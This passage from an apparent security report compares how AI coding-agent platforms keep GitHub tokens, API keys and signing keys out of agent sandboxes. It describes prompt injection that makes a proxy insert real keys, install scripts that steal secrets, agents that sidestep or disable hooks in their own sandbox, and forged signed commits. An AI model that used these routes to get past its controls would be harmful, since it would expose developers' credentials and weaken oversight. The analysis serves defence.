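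In a cloud session, this variable normally contains the placeholder "proxy-injected" instead of the real credential. When a command sends a request to GitHub, the proxy substitutes the real credential after the request has left the VM. Claude therefore exposes nothing useful if it prints the variable or copies it into a commit. But a script that needs the token for another purpose gets only the placeholder.

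The proxy also limits API requests to the repositories that the developer attached to the session. It returns an error for any other repository, even if the real credential has access to it. It also blocks downloads of complete source archives from unattached repositories, including public ones, but individual files from public repositories remain available through a different address.

This limit would probably have hindered the Nx script, because the new repository it created for the stolen data would not have been attached to the session. In the 2025 incident that Ganesan describes, the limit would also have stopped the agent from reading private repositories, unless the developer had attached them to the same session.

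The proxy blocks GitHub's GraphQL API entirely, presumably because it is harder to tell which repositories a query would touch. In GitHub's older REST API, the address of a request usually names the repository, but every GraphQL request goes to the same address, and a single query can ask about many repositories. As a result of the block, the commands `gh pr` and `gh issue` don't work, so Claude has to make the equivalent REST requests, and it can't use GitHub's project boards.

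The published limits on REST requests restrict which repository they can reach, but not what they can do there. The requests carry the developer's real credential, so Claude may have considerable power over an attached repository. For example, if a developer lets Claude respond to reviewers automatically, its replies appear under the developer's username, labeled as written by Claude Code. Anthropic warns that these replies can trigger automation that acts on comments, and suggests considering whether to disable automatic responses where a comment can deploy infrastructure.

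### How much exposure the session credential removes

One way to compare two credentials is to multiply the number of repositories each can reach by the number of hours a thief could use it. The illustrative figures below assume a token that is valid for 90 days and covers 40 repositories, and a session credential that lasts two hours and covers one.

| Case | Repositories | Hours | Repository-hours |
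|---|---|---|---|
| Thief steals the 90-day token on its first day | 40 | 2,160 | 86,400 |
| Owner revokes the stolen token after one day | 40 | 24 | 960 |
| Thief steals one session credential at the start | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Thief steals the credentials of five sessions a day for 90 days | 1 per session | 900 in total | 900 |

Comparing 86,400 with 2 somewhat overstates the benefit, because a busy developer starts many sessions in 90 days. But even the theft of all 450 session credentials in the last row would cause only about 1% of the exposure from the broad token.

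Quick revocation helps almost as much, but it depends on someone noticing the theft. Most of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked when the attacker began using them on a large scale two days later. A two-hour credential would have expired by then.

The measure's most serious omission is that it doesn't account for bad commits that remain after the credential expires. An attacker could use a session credential for a few seconds to add a back door, which would stay in the project until somebody found it. Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can keep using a stolen credential, but they do little against an attacker who acts within minutes, as the TanStack attacker did.

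The calculation also counts all repositories equally, though one that runs a company's website may matter more than 39 abandoned experiments. It ignores the difference between permission to push to a repository and permission to administer it, even though administrative permission let the Nx attacker make private code public. It also covers only what malicious code could steal from the VM. The 90-day token still exists on Anthropic's servers, and perhaps on the developer's laptop, where its exposure hasn't changed.

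### Secrets that still enter the VM

Projects often need credentials for services other than GitHub. In July 2026, Anthropic's cloud environments had no dedicated secrets store. A developer could put a key in an environment variable, but any command Claude ran and anyone else who used the same environment could read it, so Anthropic advised against doing this.

Anthropic has since filled much of this gap with network secrets. The developer stores a key and lists the websites that should receive it. A proxy adds the key to requests to those sites after they leave the VM, so Claude can use the service but can't read the key.

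The proxy never adds network secrets to requests to the main public package registries, including npm's, so a project with private packages on npm would still need a readable token, which should permit downloads only. Setup scripts, which install a project's tools before Claude Code starts, don't get network secrets either. Every session in an environment can use the environment's network secrets, regardless of who started the session, so hiding the key doesn't prevent its misuse.

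Developers can also weaken the protection for GitHub by setting `GH_TOKEN` to a real token. The token then enters the VM unchanged, where any command can read it, and Anthropic's proxy cannot control how a thief uses a copy elsewhere.

The VM's network restrictions may not stop such a token from leaving. The default list of permitted addresses includes GitHub and general addresses for Amazon's and Google's clouds, where anyone can rent storage. Even if a developer turns off ordinary network access, Claude Code still communicates with Anthropic's API, and Anthropic acknowledges that this "may allow data to exit the VM".

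The repository itself may contain secrets. If someone has committed a Claude Code approval file with a password in it, the password ends up in the VM with the rest of the project. When a developer starts a session from a local repository that isn't on GitHub, Claude Code normally uploads the repository's full history and any uncommitted changes to tracked files. On macOS and Linux, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names typical of credentials, such as .env, but on native Windows it uploads those too.

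### Self-hosted environments

Organisations can also run cloud sessions on their own machines, for example to give Claude access to internal databases. *Claude Code Self-Hosted Environment Feature Arrives* (Kazue, 2026) reports that this option became available on 7 August 2026 as a public beta for Team and Enterprise customers.

By default, the customer is then responsible for git credentials. Anthropic recommends creating a short-lived token with minimal permissions for each session. It advises against building a long-lived push credential into the image that each machine starts from, because every session using that image could read it.

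The machines also need a credential, called the environment secret, to receive work from Anthropic. Anyone who holds it can register another machine and receive sessions that colleagues started. In a fixed group of machines, any session's code can read this secret. Anthropic prefers a setup in which one machine that never runs users' code keeps the secret and gives each new machine a single-use permit.

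Customers can send git traffic through Anthropic's proxy if all of a session's repositories are on github.com. The proxy supplies credentials only for those repositories and rejects branch deletions and tag pushes, as it does in Anthropic's own VMs. If Anthropic doesn't provide the proxy for a session, the session fails to start, which is safer than silently falling back to a different credential.

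The proxy is a firm boundary only if the session has no other way to log in to GitHub. Anthropic warns that if the session can read a broad GitHub token on the customer's machine, Claude can use it to reach GitHub directly. Customers who turn on the proxy also have to remove old credentials from the machine.

### Rules in a proxy and rules in hooks

Teams can also try to restrict pushes with hooks. A git hook can examine a push before git sends it, and an agent hook can examine a command before the agent runs it. Both usually run inside the sandbox.

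Agent hooks are easy to bypass by accident. In the incident that led to the Karakun post, an agent ran a Python script that pushed to main. The hook had access only to the text of the command, which didn't show that the script would push.

Petrenko, who runs many agents on shared code, argues against relying on hooks as a boundary because an agent may have enough control over its own sandbox to disable them. He keeps the real credential in a proxy outside the sandbox, so even an agent that bypasses every other control can reach only the proxy.

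| Where the rule is | What it can examine | How code in the sandbox could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hook | The text of a command | Start a script that pushes |
| Git hook in the sandbox | Branches and commits in a push | Change or skip the hook |
| Proxy outside the sandbox | Every git request sent to it | Find another credential, or a flaw in the proxy |
| Git host | Every push, whatever its source | Use an account that may bypass the rule |

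Hooks are still useful against honest mistakes. A hook can immediately return the reason a command was blocked, and it can record commits that the agent made but never pushed, which would not reach a proxy. Teams can also add hooks when they control the sandbox but not the network around it. Petrenko uses them as an extra source of records.

In Claude Code on the web, hooks saved in a repository's settings don't run if an Anthropic-hosted session has several repositories or belongs to a larger project that Claude coordinates. A team that relies on such a hook to protect main would not have that protection in those sessions.

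A rule at the git host is the best way to protect particular branches, provided the agent has its own account. Code Storage, for example, offers a policy that allows pushes only to branches whose names begin with "agents/". A proxy is still needed to keep the real credential away from the agent, because a git host can't do that.

### Independent testing

Nobody appears to have published an independent security test of Anthropic's git proxy. The closest is *Peeking Inside Claude Code on the Web's Sandbox* (cw00h, 2025), which examined the VM a day after the service's release. It found several layers of isolation and concluded that outgoing connections worked only as web traffic through a proxy, with SSH apparently blocked. This suggests that git could not bypass the git proxy by connecting to GitHub over SSH, but cw00h didn't test the git proxy's checks on credentials, repositories or branches.

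SecurityWeek reported in May 2026 that outside testing by Guan had found that Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code on users' own computers had been effectively off in one configuration for more than five weeks. That sandbox is separate from the git proxy, so the finding doesn't show a flaw in the proxy, but it is a reason not to treat Anthropic's description of the proxy as proof that it works.

Users can test some of the documented behaviour by asking Claude to print `GH_TOKEN`, request information about an unattached repository, or push a tag to a test project. These checks would show only how the proxy handles ordinary requests. A thorough security test would also need to examine whether an attacker could construct a request that the proxy and GitHub interpret differently.

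## Placeholder credentials in Docker Sandboxes and Claude Managed Agents

In Claude Code on the web, a placeholder stands in for the GitHub token until a proxy adds the real one. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in isolation on the developer's computer, uses this method for most of the keys an agent needs. Anthropic also uses it in Claude Managed Agents, a hosted service for companies that build their own agents. The method prevents code in the sandbox from copying a key, as long as the tool sends the key unchanged in a web request. It doesn't work for most database passwords, and it doesn't limit what the code can use the key to do.

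### How Docker inserts the real key

Suppose an agent in a Docker sandbox asks GitHub which account it is using. The developer has stored a GitHub token on the host, the computer that runs the sandbox. The sandbox holds only a placeholder, which Docker calls a sentinel value. The agent's request contains that placeholder in a header, one of the labelled lines at the start of a web request:

```
GET /user HTTP/1.1
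Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer proxy-managed
```

Docker's *Manage credentials*, as of December 2026, describes what happens next. A proxy on the host checks whether the destination belongs to a service that the agent's configuration lists. The configuration also tells the proxy which header the service expects. The proxy then looks up the real token, overwrites the header and forwards the request:

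```
GET /user HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer [the real GitHub token]
```

GitHub returns the account details, and the agent has its answer without having seen the token.

Docker normally keeps the real credential in the operating system's password store. On a Linux machine without one, Docker uses a file that any program running under the developer's account can read, so malware outside the sandbox could steal the credential. Docker can also fetch the credential when needed from another program, such as 1Password or GitHub's command-line tool.

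Developers can install agent configurations, called kits, from other publishers. Docker asks the developer to approve each credential such a kit requests and each domain that may receive it. Otherwise, a malicious kit could name its own server as the destination for a GitHub token. Stored service keys are available to every sandbox by default, so a valuable key is safer if limited to the sandbox that needs it.

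### Why the proxy decrypts the traffic

HTTPS encrypts a request's headers as well as its content, so a proxy that only forwards traffic can't replace a placeholder. Firma AI's *Inject credentials*, the documentation for a similar product, says the proxy "must be able to decrypt and modify the request".

The proxy inserts the key by splitting one encrypted connection into two. It presents its own certificate for api.github.com to the tool in the sandbox. The tool accepts the certificate because the sandbox is configured to trust the proxy's certificates. The proxy then decrypts the request, adds the key, and sends the request to GitHub over a second encrypted connection. A tool that accepts only GitHub's own certificate won't connect through the proxy.

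Whoever runs the proxy can therefore read everything sent over these connections, including source code and replies. The tool also relies on the proxy to verify that the server is GitHub. Docker's proxy runs on the developer's own machine, so this adds little risk for someone who already trusts Docker's software with the key.

In Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the proxy. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that in April tests from inside a sandbox, Anthropic decrypted and re-encrypted all HTTPS traffic. Anthropic could therefore read what a customer's agent sent to other companies' services.

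A sandbox can control which hosts a program reaches without decrypting its traffic. Anthropic's sandbox runtime for users' own computers does this by default, using a proxy that relies on the host name the program supplies. This requires less trust, but the proxy can't insert a key, and a program may be able to name a permitted host while reaching a different one.

### Tools that need the real secret

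Some tools check a key's format before they send it, and may refuse to start if the key is a placeholder like "proxy-managed" that doesn't begin with the expected letters. Docker's custom secrets, an experimental feature, let the developer choose a placeholder that passes the check. Other tools accept any text. In *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, Schmid (2026) uses Google's equivalent of Managed Agents and sets the token to "dummy", which GitHub's command-line tool accepts.

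Replacing placeholders doesn't work when the client uses the secret to sign requests. A client of Amazon's cloud, for example, normally uses its secret key to calculate a signature for each request and doesn't send the key. Amazon repeats the calculation to check the signature. If the client has only a placeholder, the signature is wrong, and the proxy finds no placeholder in the request to replace. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* says that such clients don't work with its placeholders.

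OpenAI's Agents API, a hosted service similar to Managed Agents, has the same limitation. OpenAI recommends keeping the signing key in the customer's application and giving the agent a tool that requests one particular operation. This takes more work than storing a key, but it lets the customer decide which operations the agent can request.

Databases are probably the most important gap, because programs usually connect to a database through its own protocol instead of HTTP, so a proxy that edits web requests can't insert the password. Placeholders would not have protected the database passwords in Claude Code's approval files, which were over a quarter of the secrets Apiiro found. For most development work, a test database with invented data and a worthless password avoids the problem. If the agent needs real data, the developer could put a small web service in front of the database and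 keep the password in that service.

Git can also bypass this kind of substitution by connecting over SSH instead of HTTPS. Docker handles SSH separately, by letting the sandbox request signatures made with a key on the host.

Some programs ignore the settings that direct traffic to a proxy. A well-designed sandbox blocks their connections. Pluto Security removed the proxy settings in Managed Agents and tried to connect directly, but the sandbox could not look up host names, and a firewall blocked connections to IP addresses. A program that ignores the settings would stop working in that sandbox, but it couldn't send data out by connecting directly.

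### Ways a placeholder can expose the real key

A proxy can also put the real key where an attacker can read it. The risk is greatest when the proxy replaces placeholders in the body of a request, which holds the data a program submits. If prompt injection led an agent to include the placeholder in a public comment, the proxy would insert the real key as the comment left the sandbox. Anyone viewing the comment could then read the key, even though the agent never had it.

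Some services expect a key in the request body, so there is a reason to replace placeholders there. In August 2026, Docker was replacing a custom secret's placeholder anywhere in a request and recommended the feature for keys in bodies. By December, it replaced the placeholder only in headers chosen by the developer or listed in Docker's settings. Anthropic still replaces placeholders in both headers and bodies unless the developer turns one of them off, although it calls the body "the broader exposure surface".

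Destination rules can also be too broad. Anthropic lets customers list the hosts that may receive a secret or choose "unrestricted". Anthropic warns that with "unrestricted", the sandbox's network policy is the only limit on where the secret can go. According to Pluto Security, that policy allowed access to the whole internet by default in April. If both settings allow any host, a hijacked agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would replace it with the real key.

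A restricted network policy may also allow hosts that the user didn't list. Pluto Security permitted only api.github.com and found that Anthropic had added six hosts for its own operations. One was sentry.io, an error-reporting service where anyone can open an account. Pluto Security ran this test before Managed Agents had placeholders, so it is unclear whether the proxy would insert an unrestricted secret into requests to those hosts. Listing the exact host for each secret avoids this risk.

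Services can also return a secret to the sandbox, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. Docker's proxy masks custom secrets that it finds in replies, including in several common encodings. Docker says this can't catch everything. The proxy doesn't inspect messages on WebSockets, which are connections that stay open for traffic in both directions, and it can miss a secret that the service splits into pieces. Masking can also make a reply unreadable to the tool that requested it.

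Even when a service is configured correctly, it may exchange a long-lived key for a temporary access token, which Anthropic's proxy passes to the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange themselves and store the token instead of the key. For several agents, including Claude Code and Codex, Docker handles sign-in on the host and keeps the token there, although a kit's author can turn this protection off.

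| | Docker Sandboxes, custom secrets on a local machine | Claude Managed Agents | OpenAI Agents API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the proxy replaces the placeholder | Chosen or default headers | Headers and body by default | Headers |
| Hosts that can receive the secret | Listed hosts, including wildcards | Listed hosts, including wildcards, or any host the sandbox can reach | Exact host names only |
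| Secrets in replies | Masks common forms | Does not mask them | No masking described |

A wildcard such as `*.example.com` covers every host under `example.com`. This is convenient if one company controls them all, but dangerous if customers can rent some of them. Docker's cloud sandboxes require exact hostnames.

These rules come from the vendors' own documentation, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of how the proxies apply them.

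### What code in the sandbox can still do

If a developer stores a GitHub token, Docker's proxy adds it to all requests to the listed GitHub hosts, regardless of repository. Docker's example takes this token from GitHub's command-line tool, so it may work for everything the developer can access. A script like the one in the Nx packages could still create a public repository in the developer's account and upload files to it.

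But the upload would contain a placeholder instead of a working token, so the real token could be misused only through the running sandbox.

NVIDIA's agent sandbox, OpenShell, deals with misuse more directly. In an NVIDIA tutorial, the user gives Claude Code a real GitHub token, but the default policy only lets the agent read from GitHub, so the proxy blocks the first push before it reaches GitHub. Docker's credential rules don't distinguish between reading and writing. However, the tutorial tells the user to paste the token into the conversation, which is a serious weakness because the token enters the model's context. Combining a read-only policy with a placeholder would be safer.

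Infisical, which makes software for managing secrets, has a proxy that keeps the real credentials in memory and revokes any temporary ones when the agent exits. A leaked temporary credential would therefore work only until the session ended, provided the proxy shut down normally.

### How Managed Agents separates the model from the code

Anthropic released Managed Agents as a public beta in April 2026. Its first design put the program that calls Claude, the session's history and the code Claude wrote in a single container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that this was unsafe because the container also held credentials, so a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". An attacker with those credentials could then start new sessions without the original restrictions.

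In the current design, the program that calls Claude runs outside the container. It sends Claude's commands to the container and returns the output to Claude. The container therefore shouldn't need a model API key. Agents in GitHub Actions jobs usually lack this separation.

Tokens for services connected through MCP are stored in a vault outside the sandbox. To read a Slack channel, for example, Claude calls a tool, and the call goes to a proxy along with a token associated with the session. The proxy fetches the Slack token from the vault, contacts Slack and returns the result. The sandbox needs no placeholder because it isn't involved in the request.

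Command-line tools do run in the sandbox, so Anthropic later added placeholder credentials for them. *Claude Managed Agents Can Now Run on a Schedule* (VibecodedThis, 2026) reports that the feature entered public beta on 9 June. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists Notion's and Sentry's command-line tools among those that work with the feature.

Pluto Security's tests support part of this account. In April, the sandbox contained one readable credential, a signed token for the outgoing proxy. Its timestamps show it was valid for four hours, and the proxy refused it when the researchers tried it from another container. The token was therefore a session credential of little use to a thief, although it revealed which hosts the sandbox could reach.

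Pluto Security also calls the vault the platform's strongest security property, but this assessment relies partly on Anthropic's description, because the tests ran inside the sandbox and couldn't show how Anthropic stores or handles secrets elsewhere. In a companion guide, Pluto Security warns that the vault protects only the secrets stored in it. A key that the customer puts in the agent's instructions or an attached file is still readable.

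### Is a narrowly scoped token enough?

Instead of hiding a token, a developer can give the agent one with very few permissions. Anthropic argues that relying on this alone "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and that such assumptions become less safe as Claude improves. The developer has to predict every harmful use of the token's permissions, and a more capable model, or an attacker directing one, may find a use the developer missed.

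Before the Cline theft, Cline's developers had restricted the triage agent's GitHub token. The agent could still alter the release through the shared cache, because access to the cache didn't depend on the token's permissions.

But the argument is weaker as a reason to rely on the vault instead, because a hidden token has the same permissions as a visible one. If a Slack token can read and post messages, the vault can't restrict the agent to reading. hi120ki notes in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* that the vault has no way to remove one of a token's permissions. A customer who wants the agent only to read has to request a narrower token from Slack or block the tools that post messages.

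hi120ki also points out that anyone with API access to a workspace can use the credentials its members have stored there.

### Where the repository token is

Anthropic's post is ambiguous about whether the sandbox can reach the GitHub token that a customer supplies with a repository. It says that tokens are "never reachable from the sandbox", but also that Anthropic uses the repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox and then to "wire it into the local git remote".

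A git remote is a saved address that git pulls from and pushes to. The address can contain a token, which git stores as plain text in the repository's settings. If Anthropic did this, Claude could push without handling the token, as the post says, but any code in the sandbox could read the token. Alternatively, the remote may lead to a proxy that adds the token outside the sandbox.

The clearest evidence that Claude Managed Agents uses a proxy comes from *Managed Agents*, a developer reference that appears to be Anthropic's own but is available on a mirror site. It says the repository's access token "is never placed inside the container" and that an Anthropic proxy adds the token to git traffic and to API requests about the attached repository. This resembles the design of Claude Code on the web, though the reference doesn't say whether the proxy also checks what each push changes.

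As of November 2026, Anthropic's main documentation doesn't say where the token is during the session. Its *Accessing GitHub* page says that Anthropic uses the token to clone and push, and that API responses never include it.

The independent reviews also don't settle whether code in the sandbox can read the repository token. hi120ki repeats that the token is embedded in the git remote, then concludes that code in the sandbox can't reach any credentials, but reports no test. Pluto Security examined the sandbox's environment variables and network but reported no test with a repository token.

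The token is therefore probably outside the sandbox today, but the evidence is Anthropic's own statement and a document that may not be an official copy. What Anthropic did in April is less clear. A customer could check the current setup by attaching a test repository, with a token that can reach nothing else, and asking Claude to print the remote's address and git's settings. If the token appeared, it would be inside the sandbox, but its absence from that output wouldn't rule out its being elsewhere in the sandbox.

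Until someone publishes such a test, customers have good reason to choose the token carefully. For private repositories, *Accessing GitHub* lists the `repo` permission, which belongs to GitHub's older type of token and covers every private repository the user can access. The reference on the mirror site instead lists permissions for GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens, which can be limited to one repository. If the token is limited that way, a mistake in Anthropic's design would expose only that repository.

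### Removing secrets before the agent starts

OpenAI's Codex cloud, which runs coding tasks in containers that OpenAI manages, has kept secrets away from the agent more simply. According to OpenAI's March 2026 documentation, a setup script first installs the project's dependencies, with access to the internet and the real secrets. OpenAI then removes the secrets and starts the agent, by default without internet access. Vaughan (2026) described the same rule for secrets in *Codex Cloud Environments* at the end of May.

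Unlike a placeholder, this gives the setup script the real value, so the script can use the secret with any protocol or to sign a request. If the removal is complete, a hijacked agent also can't misuse the secret, because no proxy will add it to the agent's requests.

The drawback is that the agent can't do anything that needs the secret. It can use private packages that the setup script installed, but it can't download another if the bug fix needs one. It also can't query a staging database that requires a password or run tests against a live paid service. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer explains that his program calls several language models, so it needs their API keys for as long as the container runs.

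Codex cloud also offers ordinary environment variables, which remain available throughout the task. A developer could put the API keys there, but Vaughan notes that the agent can read them. Developers whose code calls paid services therefore had to choose between secrets, which the agent can't use, and environment variables, which it can steal. A placeholder would suit such code better, and OpenAI provides placeholders in its Agents API.

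Removal also doesn't protect secrets during setup, when both the secrets and the internet are available. An install script like the one in the Nx packages could steal the secrets before the agent started. Docker lets a kit combine the two methods by requesting a credential for the installation phase only. The proxy then stops adding the credential before the agent starts, unless another credential still covers the same domain.

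The setup script can also leave copies of secrets behind. Vaughan's example script saves an npm token with npm's configuration command, which writes the token to a file. In another forum thread, *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a developer's script writes a GitHub token into git's settings. OpenAI's description covers the secrets it supplied but does not mention copies made by a script, so the agent may be able to read those copies. For business customers, OpenAI shares saved containers among everyone with access to the environment, so a token left in a container could reach colleagues' tasks too.

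The only outside evidence that OpenAI removes the secrets is complaints from developers in the same thread, who reported that secrets worked in the test terminal but were missing during tasks. They thought this was a bug, but the rule would have the same effect.

Developers can keep the variable's value out of npm's settings file by saving only its name there, as Docker's instructions for private packages do. npm then looks up the value each time it runs. After OpenAI removes the variable, only its name remains in the file.

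## Commit signing with the key outside the sandbox

A placeholder can't stand in for a signing key, but Git needs only the signature, so a program outside the sandbox can hold the key and return signatures on request. An attacker in the sandbox then can't copy the key, but can still request signatures for commits the developer has never read. The harm depends on what other people take a signature to mean.

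### What a signed commit proves

When Git signs a commit, it signs a short text like this simplified one:

```
tree 8c1f...
parent 52d0...
author Ana Silva <ana@example.com>
committer Ana Silva <ana@example.com>

Fix login redirect
```

The tree line is a hash calculated from every file in the project. The parent line is the hash of the previous commit. If anyone later changes a file, the message or an earlier commit, the signature no longer matches.

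The signed text doesn't name a branch, so a signature on an abandoned experiment stays valid if someone with push access moves the commit to main. Signing also protects the author's name from later changes, but it doesn't show that the name is correct.

According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, GitHub marks a commit "Verified" if the signature matches a public key the user has added to their account. By default, GitHub doesn't check whether the named author agreed to the commit. Users can turn on a stricter setting called vigilant mode, which marks a commit "Partially verified" if it names them as the author but someone else committed and signed it, because the signature doesn't guarantee the author's consent. Neither mark depends on who wrote the code or whether anyone reviewed it.

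A Verified commit may not be signed with the developer's key. GitHub uses its own key to sign commits that people make in its web interface, so someone who takes over a developer's browser session could create Verified commits without stealing anything else. Signatures can also disappear during a merge. GitHub's "Rebase and merge" option creates modified copies of the commits, which GitHub can't sign for the contributor because it doesn't have the contributor's private key.

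### How Docker forwards the signing key

Docker Sandboxes uses SSH agent forwarding, which connects the sandbox to the ssh-agent program that holds the developer's keys on the host. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* describes the setup.

1. The developer loads the signing key into ssh-agent on the host.
2. Docker connects the sandbox to that ssh-agent.
3. The developer gives Git in the sandbox the public half of the key, so Git knows which key to request.
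4. When the coding agent commits, Git's signing program sends a hash of the commit text over the connection.
5. The ssh-agent on the host signs the hash and returns the signature, which Git stores in the commit.

Forwarding is on by default, except for agent configurations in the newest format, which have to request it. Docker says that processes in the sandbox can request signatures but "can't read or copy a private key".

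Any process in the sandbox can ask the ssh-agent for a signature, including the install script of a compromised package. The script could commit a back door under the developer's name and get a valid signature for it. The ssh-agent can't inspect the commit before signing because it receives only a hash.

Closing the connection prevents new signatures but doesn't cancel existing ones. During one session, malicious code could collect signed commits with any dates the attacker chooses, and the attacker could push them later as long as GitHub still accepts the key.

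The owner can set ssh-agent to ask for confirmation before each signature. The prompt would reveal a request made while nobody was working, but it can't show what is in the commit. Frequent prompts are also unpopular. The software company PostHog's handbook, *Security Best Practices*, treats a fingerprint prompt at every commit as a sign of the wrong setting, and tells staff to create a key that only notifies them. That advice is for commits people make themselves. An agent may make dozens in a session, so confirming each one could be even more disruptive, but a notification arrives too late to stop a signature.

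### When the signing key also logs in

SSH login also works by signature, so if the forwarded key is also the developer's login key, code in the sandbox can use it to log in to any server that accepts the key. That includes GitHub, where the code can push to every repository the developer can write to. Giving the sandbox a GitHub token with narrow permissions doesn't prevent this, because an SSH login doesn't use the token.

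Many developers probably have this problem without knowing it. GitHub lets a user register one SSH key for both login and commit signing, and Docker's example loads `id_ed25519`, a default SSH key file that holds the login key on many computers.

Registering a second key for signing helps only if ssh-agent doesn't also hold the key used for pushing, since forwarding lets the sandbox use every key the agent holds. The sandbox's network policy applies to SSH connections, so blocking them prevents code in the sandbox from logging in directly. But malicious code that can reach an outside computer without SSH could pass that computer's login requests to ssh-agent and send back the signatures.

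### A separate key for the agent

In *Sandboxing coding agents* (2026), security engineer Micah Lee describes running coding agents in Docker Sandboxes. He doesn't forward his normal ssh-agent, because that would let the coding agent reach everything his key can access.

Lee created a new SSH key for his coding agents and registered it on GitHub for signing only. A short script starts a second ssh-agent, loads only the new key into it, and restarts Docker's background service so it forwards the second ssh-agent instead of the first. Lee's own key, which he uses for both login and signing, is on a YubiKey, a hardware device that the sandbox has no connection to.

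Since the signing key can't log in, the agent needs another way to push. Lee gives each sandbox a GitHub token that covers one repository, and Docker's proxy keeps the real token on the host. The token lets the agent change code, issues and pull requests, but only read CI job results. It also lacks GitHub's separate permission to change workflow files, which is how the wfx-loot attacker usually gets CI secrets.

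Lee tested the setup by asking Claude to edit a file and open a pull request. Claude finished in 30 seconds without asking for permission, and GitHub marked the commit as Verified. Clicking the mark shows that the commit was signed with the agent's key.

Lee also sets the author name to "Micah Lee (agent)", because he thinks people should be open about their use of AI. Git reads the name from a settings file inside the sandbox, so malicious code could remove "(agent)" and still get a valid signature. GitHub would still mark that commit as Verified, because the agent's key belongs to Lee's account. Lee notes that GitHub's interface doesn't make the label easy to see even when it is intact. Readers have to check which key signed a commit to tell reliably whether it came from the sandbox.

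### How platforms sign agents' commits

Companies that run coding agents on their own servers can sign the agents' commits. On 3 April 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* that every commit by this agent now appears as Verified. Previously, the agent couldn't work in repositories with the rule "Require signed commits", which rejects any commit without a verified signature.

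GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes commits that include information a signature lacks. Each commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as the co-author, and its message links to the session logs. The signature covers the message, so removing the link from a signed commit invalidates the signature.

GitHub marks a bot's commits as Verified only if the request comes from the bot's own account and doesn't set a custom author or committer. A bot therefore can't get the mark for a commit under a person's name, which prevents the mislabelling possible with Lee's key.

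Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, signs its cloud agents' commits with a key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* says the Verified mark on these commits lets a team "confirm the commit came from Cursor".

Anthropic keeps signing keys outside the sandbox in the cloud sessions it hosts. A help text that Kazue reproduces describes an option for customers who run sessions on their own machines. The option makes "Claude" the committer and signs commits through "Anthropic's signing service, matching 1P sessions". "1P" presumably means first-party, so Anthropic's hosted sessions probably use the same service and committer name. The option is off by default, and turning it on also adds a co-author line to each commit message.

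In CI jobs, Claude Code Action leaves commits unsigned unless a maintainer chooses one of two methods. The first creates commits through GitHub's API, which signs them without a key in the job but doesn't support some git operations, such as rebasing. The second puts an SSH signing key in the job. Agents have published their own credentials from this kind of environment, so a maintainer who doesn't need those git operations should use the API.

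Malicious code in the session can probably get its own commits signed by any of these services, since the service has to accept requests from the session's git. Moving the key to the platform protects the key and makes the agent's identity harder to disguise.

### Signing after review

A developer can also keep all signing out of the sandbox by reviewing the agent's changes and committing them on the host. In Docker's direct mode, the agent edits files in the developer's own working folder, and the developer reviews and commits the changes. In clone mode, the agent works in a separate copy of the repository, and the developer fetches its branch. Docker also supports Git worktrees, which are extra working folders attached to the same repository. If the developer gives the sandbox only the worktree folder, the agent can edit files but can't use Git.

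In direct mode, a hijacked agent could alter the project's Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at points such as just before a commit. Hooks are in the project's .git folder, and Docker warns that changes to them don't appear in `git diff`. When the developer reviewed and committed the agent's work, the altered hook would run on the host with the developer's full access, including the login keys. Clone mode and the worktree are safer, because fetching a branch doesn't copy hooks and the worktree's folder doesn't contain them.

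In clone mode, the agent has usually made commits already. The developer can vouch for them without changing them by signing a merge commit, whose parent lines identify the agent's exact commits. But the "Require signed commits" rule would still reject the unsigned commits being merged, so the developer would have to combine the agent's work into a new commit and sign that.

### The four arrangements compared

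The table assumes that malicious code is running in the sandbox and that the developer hasn't added other protections.

| Arrangement | What a thief gains | What a valid signature proves | What revocation costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's key forwarded | Signatures with the owner's key, and often push access to all the owner's repositories | Someone with access to the owner's key signed the commit, possibly the agent | The owner needs a new key everywhere the old one worked, and all past signatures come into doubt |
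| Separate agent key | Signatures with the agent's key, but no login | The commit came from an environment that could use the agent's key | The owner replaces one key, and the owner's own signatures are unaffected |
| Signing by the platform | Probably signatures in the platform's name during the session | The commit came from the platform's agent | Little for one customer, who can end the session, but a stolen platform key would affect every customer |
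| Signing by a person after review | No signature, unless the reviewer misses something or code escapes to the host | The owner's key signed this exact version after the agent had finished | The same as for the owner's forwarded key, but theft is less likely |

The git host also affects what happens when a key is revoked. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* (2024) announced a permanent record that GitHub creates when it first verifies a commit's signature. A commit with this record stays Verified even if the owner later revokes the key. This keeps old history valid when people change keys or leave a company, but forged commits that GitHub verified before the revocation also stay Verified.

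The record also applies across a repository's forks. If a thief pushes a forged commit to a fork before the owner revokes the key, the commit would apparently still be Verified if it reached the original repository months later. An owner can use the record's timestamp to look for commits that GitHub verified after a suspected theft. GitHub sets this timestamp, so a thief can't choose it the way they can choose the dates in a commit.

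Harness, another development platform, takes the opposite approach. Harness' *Sign commits* explains that revoking a key marks the commits signed with it as "Revoked", and that revocation is permanent. The warning appears on every genuine commit the key signed as well as on the forgeries. With either approach, there is less to clean up if the key has signed only an agent's work, which is a good reason to give the agent a separate key even if the developer doesn't care about labelling AI-written code.

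### The Agent Authenticator proposal

An ordinary ssh-agent signs whatever it receives. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, which he proposed in November 2026, would sign only for actions that a person has allowed. The design responds to four kinds of failure that he identified in five incidents, including the Nx theft and Guan's attacks on agents in GitHub Actions:

- Ambient bearer secrets, which any program near the agent can read and use from anywhere.
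- Controls inside the agent, which text that subverts the agent can also switch off.
- Overly broad scope, where a credential permits more than the task needs and lasts longer.
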